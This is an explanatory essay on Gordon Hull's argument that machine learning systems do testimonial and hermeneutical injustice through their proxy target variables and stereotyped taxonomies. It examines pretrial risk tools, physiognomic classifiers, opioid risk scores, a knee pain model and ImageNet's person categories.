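# Gordon Hull's "Dirty Data Labeled Dirt Cheap": epistemic injustice in machine learning

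## The paper's argument and the concepts it uses

"Dirty Data Labeled Dirt Cheap: Epistemic Injustice in Machine Learning Systems" is a 2023 article in *Ethics and Information Technology* by Gordon Hull, a philosopher at the University of North Carolina at Charlotte who works on technology, law and political theory. It addresses the familiar complaint that machine learning systems, whose behaviour engineers derive from examples instead of writing out rules, often repeat or magnify the mistreatment of racial and other minorities. Hull proposes that at least some of this mistreatment is epistemic injustice, the philosopher Miranda Fricker's term for a wrong done to someone in their capacity as a knower. This account of Hull's argument is based on the article's abstract and his related writings.

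Hull supports the proposal with three claims:

1. Some systems do people a testimonial injustice through their target variables. Hull's examples are pretrial detention systems and "physiognomic" systems, which claim to read character from appearance. In both, the targets rest on "inaccurate and unjust proxies" for the thing that the system is supposed to measure.
2. Classification systems such as facial recognition commit hermeneutical injustice (Hull writes "hermeneutic"). Their taxonomies carry stereotypes, racial ones among them, and help to keep those stereotypes alive. Hull holds that this is so "almost no matter how they are derived".
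3. Epistemic injustice explains what goes wrong in such cases better than procedural unfairness, the more common diagnosis, does.

A target variable is the outcome a system's builders train it to predict. A proxy is a measurable quantity they use in place of the one that matters, and a taxonomy is the set of categories the system can sort people or things into.

Hull's claims differ in strength. Someone who accepts what he says about target variables might still hope to repair a system by finding a better proxy. His remark that taxonomies go wrong "almost no matter how they are derived" is stronger, because it implies that even a more careful list of categories would usually fail. The comparison with unfairness could be false even if the earlier claims are true, because a system might wrong people as knowers but harm them mainly in some other way.

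### Fricker's two kinds of epistemic injustice

A listener has to judge how far to believe a speaker, usually on the spot. Fricker (2007), in *Testimonial Injustice*, the first chapter of *Epistemic Injustice*, argues that listeners rely on social stereotypes to do this, and that doing so may be proper, depending on the stereotype. When the stereotype contains a prejudice against the speaker's group, the listener gives the speaker less credibility than the evidence warrants, which Fricker calls a credibility deficit. The listener may then miss a piece of knowledge, and the speaker is insulted as someone who knows things. Fricker calls prejudice about social identity (race, gender, class and the like) identity prejudice. The central case of testimonial injustice is a credibility deficit caused by the listener's identity prejudice.

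Fricker's main example comes from Harper Lee's novel *To Kill a Mockingbird*. In Alabama in 1935, Tom Robinson, a young Black man, stands trial for raping a white girl, Mayella Ewell. The defence shows that whoever beat her led with his left fist, and Robinson's left arm is disabled. Under questioning, he says he used to do her chores for nothing because he felt sorry for her. This answer ruins his case, because the white jurors cannot tolerate a Black man's pity for a white woman, and they convict him. On Fricker's reading, prejudice distorts the jurors' judgement of the evidence so that they fail to believe Robinson, rather than convicting him while privately thinking him innocent.

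For Fricker, a credibility deficit is a testimonial injustice only if it comes from prejudice. An honest mistake about a speaker's expertise does not qualify, and neither does a merely careless one, such as when a sloppy web search leads one academic to take another for a medic. The hearer wrongs the speaker by believing them less than the evidence supports, not by giving them less than their share of something scarce, since credibility does not run out. This already distinguishes testimonial injustice from an unfair distribution of goods, which bears on Hull's claim to have found something that talk of unfairness misses.

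The idea needs some adapting before it applies to software. In Fricker's account, the wrongdoer is a prejudiced hearer and the victim is a speaker. Hull's abstract puts a system in the hearer's place, but a defendant whom a court scores for risk may have given no testimony for the system to disbelieve. A later essay, *Evolving concepts of epistemic injustice* (Fricker, 2017), helps Hull somewhat by accepting a structural form of testimonial injustice that the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson had proposed. In Anderson's example, a court keeps using an old list of expert witnesses, all of them white men, because nobody has updated it. No official misjudges anyone, yet the people missing from the list never get to speak. Fricker calls this a pre-emptive testimonial injustice because it silences people before they have said anything. But Fricker also holds that nobody can properly understand testimonial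 injustice without relating it to possible exchanges between people. A defender of Hull's first claim therefore needs to explain who goes unheard when a machine produces a score.

Hermeneutical injustice concerns understanding, whereas testimonial injustice concerns belief. In Fricker's definition, as quoted by the philosopher Luis Oliveira, it occurs when "a gap in collective interpretive resources" puts someone at an unfair disadvantage in making sense of their social experiences. The standard example is Carmita Wood, who worked in Cornell University's nuclear physics department in the early 1970s and eventually quit because of a professor's persistent sexual advances. When she tried to explain to an official why she had left, she had no name for what had happened. She later told a feminist consciousness-raising group, and found that every woman in it had experienced something similar.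 The group decided to hold a public meeting and chose the term "sexual harassment" to advertise it. The behaviour was not new, and everyone had lacked a concept for it, including the professor, but the women were the ones harmed by that lack.

Such a gap is an injustice, and not just bad luck, because of what causes it. *Think Interview*, a 2023 conversation in which Fricker answers questions from the philosopher Stephen Law, traces the gap to hermeneutical marginalization, in which some groups have too little power to contribute their share to the stock of concepts that everyone can use. The results range from cases where a person cannot make sense of an experience even to herself to cases where she and everyone around her understand it perfectly well, but the employer or police officer she has to convince lacks the concept.

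The people at that second end of the range raise a further question, because a listener who lacks a concept can sometimes learn it. Kristie Dotson's term "contributory injustice" covers cases in which a marginalized group has adequate concepts and others refuse to use them. Mollema (2025), in *A taxonomy of epistemic injustice in the context of AI*, locates the wrong in that wilful refusal. Fricker reserves "hermeneutical injustice" for less deliberate failures, in which a hearer may try to understand and still fail because of a background inequality that no single listener can remove. This part of the theory suits Hull's second claim well, because it allows a well-meaning designer to build an unjust taxonomy. The example of Carmita Wood suits the claim less well, because Wood lacked a concept, whereas a system that sorts faces by a racial stereotype uses a bad one.

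Fricker gave epistemic injustice its name, but Black feminist writers had discussed these wrongs earlier. Patricia Hill Collins wrote in *Black Feminist Thought* that "power relations shape who is believed and why", which is close to a definition of testimonial injustice. Mollema traces the concept to twentieth-century Black feminist theory, and *Algorithmic profiling as a source of hermeneutical injustice* lists Cherríe Moraga and Gloria Anzaldúa, bell hooks and Linda Alcoff beside Collins among the predecessors. Starting the concept's history in 2007 would be awkward because the theory is about people whose contributions are overlooked.

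### Where the claims fall in supervised learning

Hull's terms "target" and "taxonomy" belong to supervised learning, in which engineers fit a model to examples that already have answers attached. This work has four steps. To use an example of my own, suppose an employer wants software to pick out good hires from job applications.

The builders start by choosing a target. They have to pick one measure of a "good hire" that a personnel file may contain, such as how long the person stayed or a supervisor's yearly rating, because the files don't record "good hire" itself. Hull's claim about testimonial injustice applies at this step. In pretrial risk assessment, for instance, a new arrest may stand in for a new crime.

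They then choose the categories. The ratings could become two classes, "strong" and "weak", or five grades. For software that labels photographs, the choice is much larger, since someone must list every kind of object or person the system will be able to recognize. The claim about hermeneutical injustice applies to this step, because the system cannot report anything missing from the list, and any crude category on it can be used on everyone.

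The next step is to collect examples and their labels, the answers from which the system learns. The employer can take both from old files. Image collections usually need annotators, people who attach the labels by hand, often for a small payment per task, and the title of Hull's article clearly alludes to them. Somebody also has to decide whose answers count as correct. Domínguez Hernández, Owen and colleagues make this point in *Ethical, political and epistemic implications of machine learning (mis)information classification* about software that detects misinformation, whose builders must assume that certain sources are authoritative before training can begin. Earlier choices also limit the labels, since annotators can pick only from the categories they are given. In ImageNet, a widely used collection of training images, Crawford and Paglen found a child in sunglasses filed under "failure,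 loser".

Only at the last step do the engineers fit a model. Write *x* for an application, *y* for its label and *f*(*x*) for the model's prediction. Fitting means adjusting the numbers inside *f* until the average penalty over all *n* examples,

(1/*n*) × [ *L*(*f*(*x*₁), *y*₁) + … + *L*(*f*(*x*ₙ), *y*ₙ) ],

is as small as the engineers can make it, where *L* is a penalty for predictions that miss the label. They then check the model on labelled examples that they had kept back.

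The quality the employer cared about does not appear in this formula, whose only information about what makes a good employee is *y*, the supervisor's rating. Suppose that supervisors rated women lower than men for the same work. A model that reproduces those ratings will score well on its test, and more files of the same sort will only bring it closer to the supervisors' opinion. Engineers cannot detect an error in the choice of target by measuring accuracy against that same target. Nor can they detect an error in the categories, because the test uses the list that the builders drew up. This is a good reason to look for the wrong where Hull does, in decisions that people make before fitting starts.

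The steps of choosing a target and choosing categories overlap. A yes-or-no target also sets two categories. "Likely to be arrested again," for example, is both a stand-in for dangerousness and a class into which a court sorts people. This overlap may explain why *Epistemic Injustice in Generative AI* (2024) describes Hull's view differently from Hull's own abstract. The 2024 paper reports that Hull finds hermeneutical injustice in COMPAS, a risk score that American courts use, because COMPAS classifies people by stereotype. Hull's abstract lists pretrial detention systems under testimonial injustice. The abstract is the better guide to Hull's scheme, though a single system could presumably involve both kinds of injustice.

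### Neighbouring work

John Symons and Ramón Alvarado applied Fricker's ideas to data before Hull did, in a 2022 article in the journal *Synthese* on epistemic injustice and "data science technologies", a term they use for statistical modelling as well as machine learning. Drawing examples from criminal justice, workplaces and education, they argue that these technologies can harm people's standing as knowers, that such harm matters morally even when the victims are unharmed in other ways, and that we ought to prevent or correct it when it is also unjust. Much of their argument depends on opacity. People cannot understand or review how a system judges them, so they are badly placed to respond to its judgement.

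Hull's two sources of injustice can occur without opacity. A risk score that adds up six items on a printed card is transparent, but its target can still be a bad proxy. Publishing a model's workings would partly address the complaint from Symons and Alvarado, since a defendant could then at least see what to contest, but Hull's complaint would remain until somebody changed the target or the categories.

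*Epistemic Injustice in Generative AI* groups Hull's article with other studies of classification and decision-making systems, including work on child welfare screening and on scores that rate patients' risk of opioid misuse. Researchers have since added to Fricker's original two concepts, testimonial and hermeneutical injustice. *Measuring Epistemic Unfairness for Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2026) lists about ten mechanisms, including "testimonial smothering", in which speakers hold back what they know because they expect a hostile reception.

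Hull approaches the subject through Michel Foucault, the French historian and philosopher of power. In a blog post from the year before the article, *Foucault and Epistemic Injustice (part 1)*, Hull (2022) concedes that writers who use both Foucault and the idea of epistemic injustice have tended to sweep the relation between them "under the rug". Fricker borrows from Foucault's account of power but avoids reducing knowledge to power. Fricker argues that if being counted as a knower were all there is to knowing, nobody could ever be wrongly denied that status. Hull's first claim must also avoid this reduction, because calling a proxy "inaccurate" assumes there is some fact about the defendant or job applicant that the proxy gets wrong.

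Hull leans further towards Foucault on the question of who or what does the wronging. In the abstract of a 2024 article, partly reproduced on PhilPeople, an online directory of philosophers, Hull argues that Foucault's emphasis on structures explains some of the gaps in Fricker's account. A reader who shares that view will be less troubled that a machine learning system has no prejudiced mind behind it, and will look for the injustice in the arrangements that produced the target and the categories.

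## How the choice of what to predict can wrong people as knowers

Hull's first claim connects bad measurement to who gets believed. His abstract says that the targets of pretrial and physiognomic systems are bad proxies, but how a bad proxy leads to testimonial injustice needs some reconstruction. Builders present a system as a measure of, say, dangerousness, but train it on something they have records of, such as arrests. An official then reads the output as a measure of dangerousness and gives it more weight than anything the defendant could say. The defendant ends up with less credibility than he deserves, partly because of how the police treat people like him.

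An invented example shows the arithmetic. Groups A and B have 1,000 members each, and in each group 200 people will commit an offence. Police arrest half of the offenders in group A but only a quarter of those in group B, perhaps because they patrol A's neighbourhood more heavily. Leaving wrongful arrests aside,

arrest rate = offending rate × share of offenders arrested,

which gives 20% × 50% = 10% for A and 20% × 25% = 5% for B. A model that predicts arrest perfectly will rate A twice as risky as B, although the groups offend equally.

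Hull calls such proxies both inaccurate and unjust. In the example, both figures are inaccurate because the true rate is 20%. They are unjust because one is 10% and the other is 5%, a gap that comes entirely from the police. If police caught half the offenders in each group, the figures would still be too low, but neither group would look worse than the other.

That gap can harm people who will never offend. Real tools give the same score to everyone with the same age, record and so on, so the 800 such people in A tend to share in their group's higher rating. By contrast, a model that could identify exactly the 150 people whom police will arrest would flag nobody innocent, and its failure would be the 250 offenders it missed. If one of the 800 in A and one of the 800 in B each truthfully tell a judge that they will stay out of trouble, a judge who trusts the scores starts with twice as much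 doubt about the person from A. This is close to Fricker's credibility deficit, and it can happen without any ill will from the judge.

### What pretrial tools predict, and whether judges believe them

Pretrial risk assessment tools have targets of this kind. HRDAG, a group of statisticians who work on human rights, describes them in *How Pretrial Risk Assessment Tools Perpetuate Unfairness* (2023) as estimating the likelihood that a defendant will miss court or be arrested for a new crime. Esthappan's *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2024) studied four large urban courts, and the tools in all four also used prior arrests as inputs. Uneven policing can therefore affect a score twice, through the defendant's record and through the outcome the builders chose. Esthappan adds that most pretrial tools are regressions whose inputs analysts pick by hand, not newer machine learning. That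 makes little difference to Hull's point, since both methods need a target.

New York City's score instead estimates whether a person will return for court appearances. According to the NYC Criminal Justice Agency's *Guide to Pretrial Release Assessment* (2026), it uses eight factors that the agency drew from an analysis of 1.6 million cases. Courts can record missed dates without help from the police, so the gap in the invented example would not arise in the same way. But a missed date is still a proxy for flight, the likelihood of which judges at these hearings are supposed to assess. Someone who has nowhere to live and loses track of a date is not fleeing. HRDAG quotes a public defender who complains that the tools "don't ask why someone might miss court".

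New York courts often don't believe the scores. The Data Collaborative for Justice's *Alignment with New York City’s Pretrial Release Assessment* covers 251,917 arraignments from 2021 to 2023. The tool recommended release without bail or conditions in 88% of them. Davis Vanguard's *Judges in NYC Overrule Pretrial Release Recommendations, Study Finds* (2025) reports that the figure was nearly 80% for felonies, but that judges followed those recommendations only about half the time in nonviolent cases and less than a third of the time in violent ones. Hell Gate, a New York news site, cites the same research in reporting that judges set bail on Black defendants at a rate 51% higher than on white defendants, among people charged with violent felonies whom the tool recommended for release.

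These defendants would have done better if judges had trusted the score more, which makes it hard to apply Hull's claim to every pretrial tool. The racial gap arose from what judges did with the recommendations. It does not prove that the judges were prejudiced, since the charges may have differed in ways that "violent felony" does not capture.

New York is not unusual in this. Anwar, Engberg and colleagues (2024) note in *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment* that most places treat the recommendations as advice, which judges often ignore. The review *Man and Machine* (2026) concludes that such aids have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. But HRDAG warns that judges rely too much on scores when short of time.

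Both could be right, because scores could have a small effect on average and a large one in some courtrooms. Esthappan interviewed 27 judges and found that they used scores selectively. A judge whom Esthappan calls Brown found the score most useful when he had just rushed into court and had no time to read the file. Judge Hall sometimes cited the score to justify a decision that a victim opposed. Judge Garcia routinely dismissed scores that she thought were too high or too low. Court staff most often told Esthappan that a hearing lasted five minutes, and judges in three of the four counties said that a shortage of public defenders frequently left people without a lawyer. A score is therefore most likely to decide the outcome when the defendant has the least chance to speak, which gives Hull some support.

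One of these interviews contains a more direct possible case of testimonial injustice. Judge Williams doubted her county's score because some of the information behind it came "from the defendant themselves" and might not be accurate. She may have had good reason, since defendants have a motive to slant their answers. But if she doubted the score out of prejudice, the injustice would have nothing to do with the target variable.

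Overruling a score also doesn't mean that a judge has listened to the defendant or decided well. NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* summarizes a study by Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang, who found that only a small fraction of judges in one American city outperformed the algorithm. A critic like Hull would ask how the study measured performance. If it used recorded misconduct, including new arrests, the comparison has the same weakness as that proxy.

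### Systems that read faces

Physiognomic AI is a harder case than arrests, because an arrest usually has some connection with a crime, while a face may have no connection at all with its owner's character. Stark and Hutson, in *Physiognomic Artificial Intelligence*, call the revival of physiognomy and phrenology through computer vision "a matter of urgent concern". Hull's abstract names no particular system, but two much-discussed studies show what his claim must account for.

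In 2016 Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained classifiers on identity photographs of 1,856 Chinese men. They labeled 730 of the men as criminals based on police sources, and their best classifier told the two groups apart with about 90% accuracy. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, Margaret Mitchell and Alexander Todorov replied in a 2017 essay that the two sets of pictures came from different places, and that in the published examples the non-criminals wore white collars and looked closer to smiling. The classifier may have picked up on clothes and expressions. Even if the photographs had been perfectly matched, the label would have recorded whom the authorities treated as criminals, which is the fault Hull describes.

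Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski's 2018 study of sexual orientation fits Hull's description less well. They used photographs of white Americans from a dating site and inferred each person's orientation from the gender of the partners they were looking for. Given one picture of a gay person and one of a straight person of the same sex, their classifier picked out the gay person 81% of the time for men and 71% for women. These figures are for pairs, so the classifier would not necessarily be right about 81% of men in a crowd. Wang and Kosinski thought the results were consistent with a theory that hormones before birth influence both faces and orientation. The main criticism, from the same three critics, was that gay and straight people differ on average in make-up, glasses, facial hair and the angle at which they take pictures of themselves. Such differences could explain much of the result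 without any difference in the shape of faces.

The target in this study was fairly good, since whom people tell a dating site they want to meet is better evidence of orientation than an arrest is of crime. The weak points are the inference from a photograph to an inner trait and what somebody might do with that inference. An official could apply the classifier to a person who has denied being gay, or who has chosen not to discuss it, and believe the result. That would wrong the person as a knower on a subject where they have more authority than anyone else, and a better target variable would not prevent it. Andrews, Smart and Birhane (2024), in *The reanimation of pseudoscience in machine learning and its ethical repercussions*, argue that the scientific and ethical faults of such work often have the same causes and remedies. This supports Hull's habit of treating "inaccurate" and "unjust"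 together, but the common cause need not be a proxy.

### The missing speaker

In Fricker's central case, the jurors hear Tom Robinson testify and do not believe him, but nobody testifies to a risk score. Software also has no prejudice in Fricker's sense, a judgement that resists counterevidence because the person making it is emotionally invested in it. Some systems do plainly involve speakers. *Testimonial Injustice in Governmental AI Systems* analyses systems that officials use to test or contest people's own accounts. Hull chose pretrial and physiognomic systems, where it is harder to identify a speaker.

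One reply is that the wrong is never asking people, as with Anderson's outdated list of expert witnesses. This reply doesn't fit pretrial tools perfectly, because in three of Esthappan's four courts the tool's inputs included defendants' answers about matters such as work, education and drug use. But officials can collect all these answers without learning what would stop a particular person from returning to court.

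The choice of target can make this worse, which helps Hull's argument. A defendant knows better than anyone whether he intends to commit a crime, but he has no special knowledge of whether the police will arrest him. When the builders use arrest as a stand-in for crime, the court is no longer quite estimating what he knows most about, so his testimony looks less relevant than it is. The target variable can therefore affect how his testimony is received even if no one who hears it is prejudiced. This doesn't show that a court should take his word, since he has a reason to promise good behaviour whatever he intends. Silencing him is a testimonial injustice only if his word deserved some weight and prejudice helps to explain why it got none.

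Another reply uses a distinction that Fricker takes from the philosopher Edward Craig. Hummel (2026), in *Privilege Under Review*, explains it as the difference between an informant, who conveys information, and a mere source of information, from which an inquirer gleans something. We treat a witness as an informant and a footprint as a source. A system that infers a man's honesty from his cheekbones does treat him as a mere source, but that alone doesn't make the treatment unjust. A nurse who takes a patient's temperature also uses him as a source of information, without wronging him. Hummel points out that on Fricker's account such treatment is unjust insofar as it involves prejudice, so this reply leaves open where the prejudice is.

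The most promising answer locates the prejudice in institutions. Okidegbe (2022) argues in *Discredited Data* that pretrial algorithms are biased both because their data is biased and because their builders use only data from the police, the courts and pretrial agencies, leaving out what heavily policed communities know. Suppose that police patrol one neighbourhood more because of a prejudice about its residents, and that officials keep using arrest as the prediction target after critics have explained the problem. Prejudice then causes the credibility deficit, even if no one at the hearing is prejudiced, and the officials' persistence looks much like resistance to counterevidence.

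This answer succeeds only if the history is true. Police may patrol a neighbourhood heavily because its residents keep calling them. Hummel objects that writers on epistemic injustice in health tend to presume prejudice when they should show it, and he extends the objection to institutional versions of the theory such as Anderson's. If he is right, the target variable alone is not enough to establish that a pretrial tool does people a testimonial injustice. The same proxy could be unjust in one city and merely inaccurate in another, but Hull's abstract makes a more general claim.

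### When a score displaces a patient's word

The speaker is easy to identify in a medical case that Pozzi (2023) discusses in *Testimonial injustice in medical machine learning*. The case involves software used in the United States to predict which patients will misuse opioids. In July 2020 a hospital discharged a woman named Kathryn while she was still in a precarious condition. She was told this was because some of the risk scores in her chart were higher than she seemed to realize. Pharmacies also refused to serve her. Kathryn knew that she was not addicted and had never misused drugs, but she could not overturn the score by saying so.

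Pozzi's explanation rests on Fricker's idea of a marker of trustworthiness, a sign that listeners use to decide whom to believe, such as being a gentleman in seventeenth-century England. A doctor hardly needs such markers when an X-ray shows a broken bone, but chronic pain often leaves nothing to see, so the doctor has to decide whether to trust the patient. Pozzi argues that the risk score has become the marker. In one study Pozzi cites, clinicians who saw a worrying profile for a new patient reported prescribing only for acute conditions they could verify. The company that owns the NarxCare scores, which Kathryn's doctors used, will not disclose which proxies go into them or how much weight each gets, so neither doctor nor patient can examine the score properly. A proxy such as criminal history puts racial minorities at a disadvantage because police watch them more closely.

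Pozzi grants that a prejudiced doctor can do the same harm, but a colleague may notice and correct it. A score follows the patient from one doctor to the next, and the doctors have reason to defer to it because they risk legal action if labeled overprescribers. Pozzi therefore calls the injustice structural.

This is good evidence for the part of the reconstruction of Hull's claim in which an official believes an output over the person it describes. It is weaker evidence about target variables, because Pozzi attributes the wrong to how doctors use the score. With a better target, a patient like Kathryn would still be unable to contest her score.

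Hummel accepts that NarxCare involves epistemic injustice, but for a different reason. A validation study by Gerald Cochran and colleagues compared one of its risk measures with an established screening questionnaire. Patients whom the measure wrongly flagged were more likely to report disability, poor general health and severe pain. Their illness therefore put them at greater risk of being disbelieved, and they knew things that the score did not reflect. Hummel argues that if the score had been more accurate than patients and doctors, setting their word aside might not have been an injustice. Clinicians who defer to software out of habit, which psychologists call automation bias, may be making a mistake unrelated to prejudice.

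Hummel's test is sensible within its limits, but Hull can ask what the accuracy is measured against. A score could predict recorded diagnoses of opioid misuse very well even if doctors were making those diagnoses unfairly. Hummel separates constructing a medical problem, which includes deciding what to aim at, from using a tool to solve it, and he allows that epistemic injustice can enter at the first stage. Choosing a target variable belongs to that stage, and accuracy figures cannot show whether the choice was good.

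### Patients' reports as the target

A better target might restore some of the credibility that a bad one can take from people. Hull discussed such a case in a 2025 article, *AI and Healthcare Disparities: Lessons from a Cautionary Tale in Knee Radiology*. Its abstract, on PhilPeople, refers to work on racial disparities in the diagnosis of knee osteoarthritis but doesn't name a study. The study is very probably *An algorithmic approach to reducing unexplained pain disparities in underserved populations* (Pierson, Cutler and colleagues, 2021).

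Black patients with knee osteoarthritis report more severe pain than white patients whose X-rays radiologists judge to be similar. Tradeoffs' *This Algorithm Can Help Docs Better ID Pain in Black Patients* (2021) notes that people sometimes attribute the difference to stress or economic circumstances, which would mean the extra pain comes from outside the knee. Pierson and colleagues considered whether the usual way of grading X-rays instead misses something in the knee.

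*Artificial intelligence and machine learning in pain research* describes how Pierson and colleagues trained a neural network to predict, from an X-ray of each knee, how much pain the patient reported on a standard questionnaire. An ordinary project would have trained the model to reproduce radiologists' severity grades, and the model would have learned to miss whatever they miss. The data came from a long-running American study of people aged 45 to 79 who had knee osteoarthritis or were at high risk of it. The researchers used 2,877 people for training and 1,295 others, with 11,320 observations among them, for validation. They then calculated the average difference in pain between racial groups after controlling for severity, measured first by the standard grade and then by the network's prediction.

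The network's predictions accounted for 43% of the racial disparity in pain, 4.7 times as much as the standard measures (about 9%). The 95% confidence interval for that ratio is 3.2 to 11.8, so the network clearly did better, but how much better is uncertain. Results were similar for patients with lower incomes and less education. The researchers traced the improvement to the racial and economic diversity of the people in the training data. They concluded that much of these patients' extra pain comes from features of the knee that standard grades leave out. Doctors use severity grades to decide on treatments such as knee replacement, so a better measure could give more of these patients access to surgery.

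The researchers used the same X-rays but took patients' word as the label, and the result supported what the patients had been saying. This illustrates Hull's first claim very well, because it shows how much can depend on whose judgement the builders choose as the target.

Hull nevertheless presents the case as a cautionary tale. He argues that justice in medical imaging requires attention to the whole sociotechnical system, including the people and institutions around the software, and not just to isolated properties of an algorithm. The study gives some reasons to agree. A higher severity score helps a patient only if a surgeon acts on it and someone pays for the operation. The network also left 57% of the disparity unexplained. If a woman's pain falls in that remainder, her doctor may have a new and more impressive reason to doubt her, because the software found little wrong with her knee.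 She would then be in Kathryn's position, even though the builders trained the system on patients' own reports. The patients in this study had described their pain accurately before anyone trained a network on it, and Hummel, who is more hopeful about such tools, concedes that needing AI to make certain voices heard could itself be a symptom of epistemic injustice.

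## How categories and cheap labels can fix stereotypes in place

The knee network predicted a number, the patient's own pain score, but many systems that assess people sort them into named classes. Hull's second claim is that such classes carry stereotypes "almost no matter how they are derived", and that this makes systems like facial recognition a source of hermeneutical injustice.

Fricker's standard case, though, is a missing concept rather than a bad one, so Hull needs to connect the two. The most likely connection is that a bad category on a closed list takes the place of a better one. UTKFace, a collection of over 20,000 face photographs from the University of Tennessee, records gender as zero for male or one for female, according to Crawford and Paglen's history of training sets. A gender classifier trained on those labels has to classify every face as male or female. A non-binary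 person may understand their own gender well, but anyone who relies on the software will get that person's gender wrong.

Sometimes the needed category is missing altogether. Researchers led by a Cambridge doctoral student trained a drone system to spot violence, using 2,000 images of volunteers who pretended to punch, stab, shoot, kick and strangle. Crawford and Paglen point out that the dataset contains nothing for actions that look violent but aren't. Two friends play-fighting at a festival know what they are doing, but the software has no category for it. Fricker's account covers cases like this, in which only the other party lacks the concept.

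Facial recognition is an awkward example for Hull to use, because in the narrow sense it means matching a face to a particular person, and the classes in such a system can simply be people's names. Hull presumably means the term broadly, since racial categories appear in software that estimates race, gender or age, and in the datasets that developers use to train and check both kinds of program. *Automated hermeneutical injustice*, a blog post from the computational law research project COHUBICOL, reaches a similar conclusion starting from the case of the computer scientist Joy Buolamwini, whose face a system detected only when she wore a white mask. That failure is serious, but more varied photographs might fix it without any change to the categories, so it differs from the fault described in Hull's abstract.

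### From a dictionary to a face classifier

Dataset builders can inherit a taxonomy from a reference work. ImageNet's creators wanted pictures of everything, so they took their categories from the nouns in WordNet, a database of English that Princeton researchers developed in the 1980s. WordNet groups synonyms into concepts and arranges the concepts in a hierarchy, with "chair" under "seat" and "seat" under "furniture". By Crawford and Paglen's count, 2,833 of ImageNet's categories fell under "person", including "grandfather" and "cheerleader" but also "debtor", "kleptomaniac", "Jezebel" and racial slurs.

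A dictionary can define "debtor" because people use the word, without implying anything about what debtors look like, but an image dataset that uses it as a category needs pictures of debtors. ImageNet's creators gathered candidate images from search engines, then paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to check whether each image showed the thing named. The workers got through an average of 50 images a minute. When they saw a stranger's photograph beside the word "debtor", they had only the stranger's appearance to go on. The resulting labels resemble physiognomy, the practice of judging character from appearance, even if nobody involved believed in it. Crawford and Paglen found a young woman on a beach towel labeled "kleptomaniac" and a pregnant woman asleep in an aeroplane seat labeled "snob".

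Other stereotypes were already in ImageNet's category hierarchy before anyone chose a picture. The hierarchy placed "hermaphrodite" under "bisexual", and "bisexual" under "sensualist". Mechanical Turk workers could not have corrected this, however carefully they labeled the pictures.

Crawford and Paglen trained a model on ImageNet's "person" categories alone, to show what a model would learn from them, and put it online as ImageNet Roulette. When a visitor uploaded a photograph, the program found the face and the model returned a label, so a word from a dictionary became a judgement about a stranger. But this was a demonstration by critics. Researchers mostly used ImageNet to recognize objects, and its annual competition left the "person" categories out. ImageNet is good evidence of how a taxonomy picks up stereotypes, but much weaker evidence that anyone was worse off as a result. A woman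 whom the program calls a kleptomaniac is insulted, but she isn't confused about herself. She suffers a hermeneutical injustice only if someone whose understanding she needs, such as an employer, takes the label seriously.

In January 2019 about 1.2 million photographs in the "person" categories went offline. A team that included some of ImageNet's creators then reviewed the categories. In *Towards Fairer Datasets*, Yang, Qinami and colleagues (2020) marked 1,593 of the 2,832 categories as unsafe because they were offensive or sensitive. Of the other 1,239, only 158 were words that people could readily picture. Fewer than 6% of the categories were therefore both safe and easy to picture, which fits Hull's "almost" fairly well. Still, some did meet both criteria, and a photograph can show that someone is playing tennis. The removals also came late, since people had already downloaded such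 collections many times and built systems on them.

### Lists that designers write themselves

Designers who write their own list of labels can leave out the slurs, but they still have to decide how many kinds of people there are. UTKFace has five races: White, Black, Asian, Indian and "Others". Crawford and Paglen compare this with apartheid South Africa, which divided its population into four. Officials classified people by "appearance and general acceptance or repute", and reclassified many of them, some more than once. If a person's race could change on review, the categories hardly recorded a fixed fact about the body, though the classification caused enormous harm. A face dataset has nothing like that power over people, but it repeats the assumption that an observer can tell a person's race from their face and record it as a single digit.

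IBM's "Diversity in Faces" is a better test of Hull's claim, because its makers were trying to do the right thing. Critics had shown that the company's software often failed on people with darker skin. IBM responded with a collection of almost a million photographs, balanced by skin tone, age, gender and facial structure. Its researchers thought skin colour was too crude a measure, so they added others, including facial symmetry and skull shape. In trying to correct one injustice, IBM thus brought back a kind of measurement that nineteenth-century race scientists had used to try to prove that white people were superior. The dataset also treated gender as binary, and took its age and gender labels partly from the guesses of three Mechanical Turk workers per picture.

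Designers may still have good reason to use such categories. Anyone who wants to find out whether a system fails more often on darker-skinned women has to sort the test photographs by skin tone and gender. A taxonomy that would be objectionable at a border checkpoint may be the only way to detect errors in the checkpoint's software. If Hull's phrase "almost no matter how they are derived" means that a list's origin and content settle whether it is unjust, this example is a reason to doubt it, because how people use the list seems to matter at least as much.

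Hull could answer that even accurate and useful categories have a drawback. Krishnan (2025), in *Over-intelligibility*, describes concepts that truly apply to a person and help others understand that person, but hinder them as a knower by standardizing how they think. Someone who has learned to describe all her moods with seven labels might stop noticing the moods that fall between them. This argument would extend Hull's claim to taxonomies that contain no false stereotypes. But ordinary language also standardizes thought, so the objection would apply to every shared concept, not just to those used in machine learning.

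### Cheap labels and shared mistakes

The phrase "dirty data" in Hull's title may suggest that the remedy is cleaning. For some faults it is. Suppose that three annotators decide independently whether a picture shows a tennis player, and that each is right with probability *p*. The majority is right with probability

*p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*).

If *p* is 0.8, this comes to about 90%, and with five annotators it rises to 94%. Cheap labels can therefore be good if the builders buy several for each picture. The remaining mistakes still matter. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets* examined ten datasets and found that mistakes in test labels can change which model looks better. With corrected ImageNet labels, the smaller ResNet-18 overtakes ResNet-50 if the share of originally mislabeled examples goes up by 6%. But money and patience can reduce these errors.

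Adding annotators makes labels less accurate when the annotators share a prejudice. Suppose a stereotype about some group leads each annotator to label its members correctly only 40% of the time. By the same formula, a majority vote of three is right 35% of the time and a majority vote of five only 32%, with more votes behind the wrong answer.

Combining annotators' answers doesn't make the label "kleptomaniac" more reliable, because they can't see from a photograph whether someone is a kleptomaniac. If ten annotators agree on the label, they have shown that they share an idea of what a kleptomaniac looks like. That shared idea is a stereotype, and a model trained on their labels will reproduce it.

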